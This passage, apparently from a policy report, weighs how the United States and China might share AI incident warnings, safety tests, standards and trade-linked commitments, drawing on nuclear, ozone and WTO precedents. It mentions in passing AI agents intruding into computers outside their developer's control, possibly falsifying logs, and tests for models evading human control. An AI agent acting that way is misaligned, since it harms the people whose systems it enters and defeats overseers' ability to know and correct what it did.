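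The convention's threshold for notification is written in terms of harm, so the state where an accident happens makes the first judgement about whether it must warn others, though it has the most reason to hide the accident. An AI agreement with a similar threshold would have the same weakness. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and many suspected the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible and notified nobody of an accident. Because the amounts reaching other countries were small, it could have argued that it had no duty to notify them.

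### Routine messages

The risk reduction centres opened in 1988, with duty officers in Washington and Moscow around the clock. They exchanged thousands of messages, including notices of missile launches and later the data required by arms control treaties. Most were routine, which helped the staff learn the equipment and formats before anything went wrong.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents. That extension is probably the nearest precedent for an AI channel. The United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia kept denying that it had interfered, so the two governments still disagreed about whether there had been an incident.

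A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the news never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI warning sent to a finance ministry could fail in the same way if the ministry didn't pass it on to someone who could disconnect a server.

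### Channels that Beijing closed

The record of channels between China and the United States is less encouraging than that of the Cold War channels between Washington and Moscow. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including planned talks between commanders and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate and against several kinds of crime. High-level military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

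On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. A telephone link for this purpose had existed between the two militaries since 2008, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

In July 2024, after only one round, China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

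In all three cases Beijing stopped talking when tension rose, which is when a warning line matters most. One explanation is that Beijing used silence to show displeasure without using force. American officials have also described a Chinese view that such lines are like seat belts for a reckless driver, because they let American forces operate near China with less fear of the consequences. By that logic, Beijing could see a channel for AI incidents as a licence for American developers to take more risks.

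But in September 2024, two months after suspending the arms control talks, China gave Washington advance notice before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. It evidently wanted to reduce the chance that someone would misread the launch. The AI channel may be more like that case, since an American AI agent could easily enter Chinese computers, and China would then want an explanation. The two militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication also suggests that Beijing's attitude has softened. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, read the September measures as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

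### Why a state might keep quiet

In the game described earlier, a state that loses almost nothing by being cheated should try cooperating if there is at least a 6 percent chance that its rival is honest. An incident channel is close to that case. A state that relied on the channel could still lose something, for instance by searching its own networks less carefully, but it can avoid this by searching as carefully as before.

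The sender of a warning has more to lose than the receiver. Sending one means admitting fault, and may lead to lawsuits against the company and demands for compensation. The rival also learns what the newest model can do. If the agent is exploiting an unpatched security hole, describing the hole helps the rival's hackers as well as its defenders.

Silence is also hard to punish, because a government can say it didn't know, and often that will be true. OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until nine days after the attack began. An outside government couldn't have told whether OpenAI was unaware of the connection or hiding it.

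### Why a warning might not be believed

A state that attacks on purpose has a strong incentive to call it an accident. Suppose Chinese investigators find an American AI agent in a government network and estimate a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. The US government then says it was an accident. If it would be equally likely to say this whether or not the attack was deliberate, the investigators' estimate should stay at 20 percent.

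A more useful warning would contain something that an attacker wouldn't want to give away, such as a full list of the machines the agent had entered and the passwords it had stolen. A spy who handed these over would be ending his own operation. Suppose an innocent government sends such a warning after 90 percent of accidents, and an attacker sends one after only 10 percent of attacks:

| What the investigators receive | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
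|---|---|
| A bare statement that it was an accident | 20% |
| A detailed warning | 3% |
| No warning | 69% |

Because silence now looks suspicious, an innocent government has a strong reason to speak. But if its companies tell it about only half of their accidents, it can send warnings after only 45 percent of them, and the chance that a silent government is guilty falls to 29 percent. Investigators would then learn much less from silence, and a guilty government could pass for one that hadn't been told of an accident. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that domestic reporting both supplies the channel with warnings and makes silence more informative.

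### Designing the channel

Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. The two governments could agree to send a warning after certain events that both can observe, such as an AI agent entering a computer outside its developer's control, and use estimates of harm only to decide how senior the recipient should be. A short first notice could state the time, the systems affected and whether the agent is still running. An explanation could follow once the developer understands what happened, and the sender could correct it later, since an early account may be based on falsified logs.

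The sender wouldn't need to reveal how it built the model. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details. It would also help if both sides agreed not to publish a notice or use it for anything except repairing the damage, although nobody could verify that an intelligence agency had complied. A government could therefore report an intrusion but withhold details of the security hole until a fix existed.

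Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. They could send a test message every day and a routine summary every month, even when there was nothing to report. The receiving side could be required to acknowledge each message within about an hour, without having to accept the account in it. A missed acknowledgement would quickly show that a line had failed or that someone had decided to stop answering.

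No wording in an agreement can prevent that decision. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* noted that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. If the incident line runs through their offices, a tariff dispute could close it. A suspension would be less automatic if technical staff had their own line and standing instructions to keep answering during a dispute, because a leader would have to order the suspension separately and give up warnings about the other country's agents as well.

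## Can rivals share safety tests and research?

An incident channel carries news of harm that has already begun, whereas a safety test can reveal a dangerous ability before the developer releases the model. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected could mean anything from a slide presentation to Chinese experts testing an unreleased American model, and the risks differ a great deal:

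| Activity | Example | What a state risks |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms and test formats | Both countries report hacking scores in the same way | Very little |
| Exchange of test methods | American testers explain how they check whether a model can help make a pathogen | The rival learns to improve the ability as well as measure it |
| Joint testing | Experts from both countries test one model together | The rival sees the model, the test or both |
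| Recognition of results | A regulator accepts the other country's test instead of running its own | A false result lets a dangerous model through |

Test scores mean little without a common format. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent, a tester who allows ten will report 89 percent, and both will be right. To compare their results, the two testers need to agree on how many attempts to allow, which tools and how much computing power the model gets, and whether to switch off its safeguards.

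This is largely a coordination problem. Neither country gains much from using its own definition of "attempt", though each might prefer the format that makes its own models look better.

Exchanging methods and testing models together both expose more secrets. Recognizing each other's test results needn't expose many, but it takes the most trust, because each country relies on results it didn't produce. Spot checks would help. If a Chinese institute certified 40 models and falsified four of the results, American testers who repeated ten of the tests at random would have about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one falsified result. But they could retest only the models they could obtain, which might exclude the unreleased ones they would most want to check.

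### Standards that both countries write

American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together. In 2017 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish voluntary technical standards, set up a joint committee on AI called SC 42. The American national standards body runs the committee's secretariat. The committee's first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei, and its first full meeting was in Beijing in 2018. It has kept working through the tariffs and chip controls imposed since then.

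One of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines basic AI terms. Another, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to manage its AI work by deciding who is responsible, assessing the risks, keeping records and correcting problems. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. Neither standard covers how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and this omission may be one reason the committee has survived.

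Even routine technical standards can cause disputes between rivals. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, so a company gains an advantage abroad when its preferred design becomes the standard. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, describes how Chinese companies have benefited from telecommunications standards that they promoted, but treats such misuse as the exception. The Trump administration is more suspicious, and its 2025 AI Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including those that set standards.

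### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, searched for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They then sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed, and two of the researchers rated the overlap on each topic:

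| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users who know too little about a system | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; models that nobody can explain | Evaluations; simulated attacks on models; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
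| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are unsurprising, since every government wants reliable systems. On evaluations, where the overlap is moderate, the United States and China both wanted developers to test models before release, but they were worried about different things. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on how much a model would add to someone's ability to make a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what the internet already offers. The closest Chinese test, from the state-linked institute CAICT, treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography.

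These two approaches can give opposite results for the same model. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent, but refuses to, would pass a test of its answers to users and fail a test of its abilities once the refusals are removed. Removing refusals is easy when a model's weights are public. So the two governments would have to agree on what they are measuring before a shared format could help much.

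The study is already partly out of date. About 85 percent of its American passages came from the executive branch, prominently including Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese policy has also changed. A standards committee added chemical and biological weapons to a draft in 2024 and removed them from a later version, but its broader safety framework of September 2025 covers both weapons misuse and loss of control. The two countries may therefore be closer on dangerous capabilities than the study found, and further apart on bias, which the Trump administration sees very differently from Biden's.

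Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the work among three channels. Governments would discuss tests that bear on national security and ways to keep dangerous models from non-state groups. ISO or a new forum would handle the safety of ordinary commercial products, and unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas such as compute thresholds. This seems sensible, because a dispute over national-security tests need not then stop work on the reliability of customer-service chatbots.

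### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint safety research. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other technologies, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then look for these dangers in four areas of research:

| Area | What could go wrong | What would reduce the danger |
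|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | A partner learns about the other's chips, or plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols and good practice | Politics distorts the text | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Share simple testing software instead |
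| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also make it more useful | Start with subjects such as false or biased answers |

They think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols. Verification mostly confirms a developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used for training, so the research needn't teach either side to build a better model. Protocols record existing knowledge. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent for rivals working together on verification.

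I am a little more worried about verification than they are, if only because a method for checking chips has to work on real chips.

 

Research on designs that haven't been built is safe enough, but each side would eventually have to test the method on hardware it wants to protect. The paper also rates only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later work, so an area can look suitable simply because little is at stake in it.

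### Joint tests without China

The main international forum for testing AI models includes the United States but not China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

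The network's members have run several tests together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Mandarin was one of the languages, although no Chinese institute took part. Another test, in July 2025, covered AI agents and had a section on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluation.

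Even these friendly governments promise each other little. Their network's mission statement, reproduced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, says that members may share the results of their domestic tests "as appropriate", so each can keep any result to itself. Rivals are unlikely to promise more than this at first.

China had no official national safety institute when the network began. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, not a government testing agency, and it does not belong to the network. CAICT runs its own tests, and the standards committee TC260 writes the safety requirements that regulators use when they register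 chatbots. Because this work is spread across several bodies, an American official would have trouble choosing a single Chinese counterpart.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could download the models without permission. CAISI found them less capable and less secure than American models, and also scored how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Beijing would be unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral judge after that, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese institute that tested American models for political content.

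Joint testing would also benefit China more than the United States. The United States can already download and test many of the best Chinese models, while most of the best American models are not available to download. A trial on models with public weights would avoid this problem because neither country would be showing the other anything new, and the experts could still find out why their scores differed.

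Neither government appears to have published a shared test method since the Shenzhen summit, or to have announced that the exchange Bessent expected took place.

### When a safety test helps a rival

The main objection to sharing safety knowledge is that much of it is dual use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people have rated highly. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful and can teach it Communist Party ideology just as well. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

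Sharing a test can more directly improve a rival's abilities. A hacking test consists of some practice networks and a program that checks whether the model broke in. A developer can train a model on the same materials by letting it try thousands of times and reinforcing whatever works. A rival given the complete test could therefore use it to teach its model to hack. That would also spoil the test, because a model that had practised on the tasks would get a misleading score.

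Testers can keep their tasks and practice networks secret and still explain which abilities they look for, how many attempts they allow and what score would worry them. The rival then has to build its own test, which takes longer but leaves each country with tasks that the other's developers haven't seen. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure environments in which a tester can run an evaluation without revealing its data.

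RAND raises a second worry, that better safety methods, or "seatbelts and brakes", might encourage China to move faster with AI. Even a method with no direct use in building AI could do this, by making the Chinese army or a power company more willing to rely on AI. If a method makes each risky use of AI 25 percent less likely to end in an accident, the total number of accidents falls only if risky uses increase by less than a third. Nobody knows how strongly governments would respond to safer AI, but the response would have to be large to cancel the benefit completely.

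### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced this choice before with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It guards against thieves and against officers acting without orders. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union soon afterwards. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks at a public conference that December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. As Bucknall and colleagues note, early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising secrets about the weapons. Soviet engineers could build their own version without letting any American see a Soviet warhead. The United States also stood to benefit, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer might well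 have been aimed at an American city.

The United States did not give the same help to China or Pakistan. By the 1990s, when China was interested, American locks were more sophisticated and more closely tied to the workings of the warhead, so explaining them would have revealed more. There was also little trust between the United States and China. Their weapons laboratories had begun an exchange on protecting nuclear material in 1994, but it collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls China as a latecomer eager to learn from a pre-eminent United States. Washington therefore stood to give away more secrets than it gained.

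American officials feared that helping Pakistan control its nuclear weapons more tightly would lead it to keep them closer to readiness, which could raise the overall risk, according to RAND. It was also unclear whether such help was legal, because the United States had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help countries such as Pakistan acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its arsenal. After 2001, the United States instead paid for training and for equipment to guard Pakistani sites.

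The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American decisions of this kind in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies two conditions in his work: the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A state can share a simple safety device by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information.

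For AI, this suggests sharing whatever fits in a short description. For example, advice to test a model again with its safeguards switched off is useful and reveals almost nothing. But a complete method for controlling a powerful agent might work only with one company's training data and software, so the company's engineers could hardly teach the method without discussing both.

RAND also concludes from the PAL cases that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation possible. Scientists from both superpowers had been meeting at the unofficial Pugwash conferences since 1957, while there was much less contact with Chinese and Pakistani weapons experts. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of those contacts from that of the early locks' simplicity. But keeping experts in touch takes few resources. NTI (2026) says that strategic competition has derailed official US-China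 engagement on nuclear security, but experts from the two countries still met in July 2026, at a centre near Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

Sharing AI safety methods can be riskier than sharing PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, because some safety methods also make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But much AI safety research is public, unlike nuclear weapons design at the time, and an official's refusal to discuss a published method doesn't keep it secret. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

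RAND is wary of sharing unpublished methods with China because it thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. It accepts that the usual reply, that China's researchers would soon discover the methods anyway, is partly true. It prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as risk management, the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, and China's experience with incident reporting.

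### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more open to technical discussions. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The two would also share information about some threats and test methods, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. They could discuss, for example, tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control.

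Sheehan would judge each method by how much it improves safety compared with capability. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. No one can measure safety that precisely, and a 2 percent gain in designing pathogens is worse than a 2 percent gain in translation. The rule still separates easy cases from hard ones fairly well. If a technical exchange looked too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

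He also expects the two countries to learn from each other. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety, but China has run a system of compulsory registration and testing for four years, along with rules on labelling AI content and on companion chatbots. He wants the United States to study how the Chinese system works without copying China's controls on speech.

The other benefit is that each side would know more about what the other is doing. Leaders with no information will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win the race, which gives them a reason to do the same. Sheehan thinks that during a dialogue the Americans could often tell whether the Chinese side had really thought about a risk, without relying on an official's claim that Beijing takes it "very seriously".

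That is plausible, but a delegation's knowledge of the risks is weak evidence about what happens inside companies. Soviet microbiologists understood the dangers of anthrax, and the Soviet Union still made weapons from it. Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action and says that American officials should combine what they hear with an analysis of China's interests.

His approach avoids most of the cheating problem because neither side's safety work depends on the other's. If China stopped testing, American developers would have just as much reason to test their own models. For the same reason, the approach doesn't help with safety measures so burdensome that each country would adopt them only if the other did too.

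### Does a common standard change what firms do?

Standards that record what everybody already knows are the safest to negotiate but the least likely to change anything. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company can earn a certificate by following an orderly process for managing risk, while deciding for itself how much risk to accept. A careful developer probably did most of this already, and a reckless one could complete the paperwork without taking fewer risks.

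Some evidence suggests that a common promise can do more. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, only three leading developers had published frameworks explaining how they would handle dangerous capabilities. At the summit, 13 others agreed to publish one by the Paris summit the following February. By then about a dozen companies had done so, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed but does not appear to have met the deadline. Most of the companies that published were doing so for the first time, but publishing a framework is much easier than following it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

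A standard has more effect when a regulator relies on it. TC260's requirements for generative AI are technically not law, but Chinese developers have to show they have done the required tests before registering a public chatbot. If Chinese and American experts agreed on a test for dangerous biological knowledge and TC260 copied it into those requirements, Chinese companies would have to run it. American federal law appears to have no equivalent requirement, so the same test might remain voluntary there unless buyers or a government made it a condition of sale.

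Even a voluntary reporting format could put some pressure on developers. If every report on a new model has a line for its score on the biological test, with safeguards off and ten attempts allowed, a developer that skipped the test has to explain why or leave a blank that journalists, customers and foreign governments can see. But a company that expects a bad score may prefer to leave the line blank, and outsiders can't tell whether the format changed a developer's behavior.

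## Can trade rules carry AI safety commitments?

Governments can give force to a safety standard by making access to their customers and technology depend on meeting it, because AI developers want both. The United States already restricts the AI chips that China may buy, and the European Union (EU) requires safety evaluations of the largest models sold there. Neither measure is part of an agreement between the United States and China.

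### How trade agreements enforce themselves

Trade agreements can survive a lot of cheating because governments can divide trade into small pieces. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promises a maximum tariff on each of several thousand kinds of goods. If it breaks its promise on steel, it has still kept its promise on shoes, and its partners can respond with a tariff on goods of similar value.

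Under WTO rules, a member that wins a case may retaliate only up to the value of the trade it has lost, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. In 1999 they let the United States retaliate against $116.8 million a year of European exports because the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU kept its ban and put up with the tariffs for about a decade.

Trade agreements also have escape clauses, which let a government temporarily raise a tariff if a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and keep, as long as a government has to give something up to use one. A government facing a sudden domestic crisis can then suspend one promise and keep the rest.

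President George W. Bush invoked the escape clause in March 2002 to impose tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The WTO ruled that he hadn't met the clause's conditions, and the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the EU's took effect. European steelmakers got no compensation for the sales they had lost, since WTO remedies don't cover past losses.

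This system would work fairly well for a minor AI commitment, such as filing a test report on time. A state that missed the deadline could lose a small tariff preference until it filed. But a government can choose to accept a measured penalty rather than comply, as the EU did over beef. A government that expected a lasting military lead from a secret training run would readily accept a tariff on exports such as furniture.

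### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to make countries join. Its members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it obeyed the limits.

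The economist Scott Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban helped turn a problem of cheating into a coordination problem. Suppose that staying out saves a country 20, because it can keep using cheap ozone-depleting chemicals, but costs it 1 for every member it can no longer trade with. The country stays out when the treaty has ten members but joins when it has thirty, and then has no reason to leave. Every country had joined by 2009, but the trade ban was only part of the reason, because the treaty also paid poorer countries to switch and companies found substitutes fairly quickly.

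The treaty also had a serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries should have stopped making it by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Beijing cracked down on illegal producers and emissions fell again, without any trade sanctions. The stations could detect the gas because it drifted across the border, as fallout from open-air nuclear tests does, but a secret AI training run releases no such airborne evidence.

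An agreement on frontier AI would depend on the United States and China, and there would be no large group of members to pressure either into joining. But if the two did agree on a rule, they could refuse to sell chips or computing power to countries that rejected it, and those countries would have few other suppliers. The Montreal method is therefore better suited to spreading a US-China agreement than to producing one.

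### Reactors in return for inspections

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their records of nuclear material and inspects their plants. In return, the treaty entitles them to the fullest possible exchange of civil nuclear technology. Members may export reactor fuel and specialised equipment to those countries only under safeguards.

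Safety conditions on exports can fail when suppliers rely on a buyer's promise, or when they drop a condition because they want something else from the buyer. Both happened with India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions of sale, and in 1992 they began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear plants. In 2008 they exempted India from this requirement at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India.

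There is also some evidence that civil nuclear help spreads the ability to make weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The help may not explain the whole pattern, because countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought help for that reason. Civil nuclear help is still an awkward precedent for selling chips in return for good behaviour, because a buyer can keep the chips after the good behaviour ends.

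In an AI agreement, the United States and China would also be in a different position from most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards. In effect, they and the other suppliers made a bargain with countries that lacked nuclear technology. In AI, China lacks the best chips but has almost everything else it needs to develop the technology.

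### Product rules

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets each country set safety requirements for products, provided that it treats foreign and domestic goods alike and restricts trade no more than the safety goal requires. Governments must announce draft rules that could affect trade and consider foreign comments. The EU announced its draft AI law this way in 2021, which gave the United States and China a chance to object.

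A rule that follows an international standard also has some legal protection, because under the agreement it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If the joint standards committee, which includes American and Chinese experts, agreed on a test for dangerous capabilities, either country could require the test with less fear of a complaint from the other.

But the agreement covers only goods, and a company that lets customers use its model over the internet is probably selling a service, for which WTO rules on technical standards are looser. The agreement also limits the safety rules that governments choose to adopt but doesn't require them to adopt any, so a country with no AI tests would comply.

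### The security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that still governs trade in goods, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must fall into one of a few categories, such as trade in nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, and measures in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies.

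WTO panels, which hear disputes first, have disagreed since 2019:

| Year | Measure | Did the panel accept the security defence? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit | Yes |
| 2020 | Saudi measures against Qatar, including a refusal to act against a pirate broadcaster | Yes, except on the broadcaster |
| 2022 | American tariffs on steel and aluminium | No |
| 2022 | An American order to label Hong Kong goods "China" | No |

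In the Russian case, the panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. The 2022 panels found that the American measures did not respond to an emergency serious enough to qualify. The United States rejected both findings and appealed.

The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, has had too few judges to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. China, the EU and some other members have set up a substitute, which the United States has not joined.

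China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, two months after they began. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security questions. China does not appear to have requested a panel. Its commerce ministry still called later American limits on AI exports a "blatant violation of international multilateral trade rules", according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). A panel might not agree, since the WTO's security exception covers goods that supply a military establishment even indirectly, and the stated purpose of the controls is to slow Chinese military modernisation.

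Earlier disputes between the same countries went better. In 2014, when the appeals court still worked, China lost a case over its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and removed the quotas within months. But China had defended those quotas as conservation, and it now presents its mineral controls as a matter of national security.

An AI safety commitment written into an ordinary trade treaty would be subject to the same security exception. Either side could suspend the commitment by declaring AI a security matter, which both already consider it to be. The treaty could say that the exception doesn't apply to that commitment, but a government that thought its security was at stake would probably ignore this.

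### What happened to the Phase One deal?

In January 2020 the United States and China signed a trade agreement, known as Phase One, that didn't depend on the WTO. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Complaints went first to officials, then to ministers. If the ministers failed to agree, the complaining side could impose a proportionate penalty without a neutral judge's approval.

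Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated in 2022 that China had bought 57 percent of what it promised, about $289 billion out of $502 billion. That was less than it would have bought by continuing at its 2017 level, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall.

China could hardly have hidden the shortfall, because both governments publish trade figures every month, within weeks of the trade itself. Yet Washington imposed no new tariffs in response. It had kept most of its earlier tariffs under the deal, so it had fewer penalties left to use, and new ones would have raised prices for Americans when inflation was high. The US Trade Representative opened a formal investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended.

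This is a problem for the theory that trade promises are self-enforcing because cheating is visible. The injured side also has to be willing to retaliate, even though retaliating hurts it too. If the United States wouldn't do that over $200 billion of exports, Beijing might doubt that it would over a late report on an AI incident.

### Chips and rare earths

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022. Since then each government has found something that the other needs and restricted it:

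| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | Complains to the WTO in December |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to weaker chips and more countries | Requires licences for graphite exports |
| December 2024 | Adds fast memory chips and more tools, and lists 140 companies | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
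| April 2025 | Raises tariffs sharply | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies | Widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
| January 2026 | Allows licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | Later restricts H200 imports itself |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips abroad | Extends its mineral suspensions by two months |

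Firms adapted quickly to the first chip export controls. Those controls depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in 2023 the Commerce Department replaced this test with one based on performance density, which measures computing power relative to a chip's size. The department also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop companies from sending chips to China through third countries. The December 2024 round, described in ETN's *USA asetti lisää kiinalaisyrityksiä mustalle listalle*, covered the memory that AI chips need as well as the chips.

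China's minerals also give it leverage. It supplies roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earths, according to China Focus. In 2025, when tariffs on both sides briefly passed 100 percent, Beijing used its position in refining to show that it could halt industries from cars to defence, according to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*.

In November 2025, China paused its sweeping controls on rare-earth magnets in exchange for an American rollback of wider curbs on Chinese companies, according to *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* (Lowenkron, 2025). So Washington can bargain with its technology controls. But it gave up a rule that was only weeks old, kept its main limits on chips, and got minerals in return, with no safety commitment.

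The H200 was a larger concession. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy this chip, which is less powerful than Nvidia's newest ones. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States or reduce supply there. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The United States charged a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the country.

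Beijing then held most of the chips back, because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic ones. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why.

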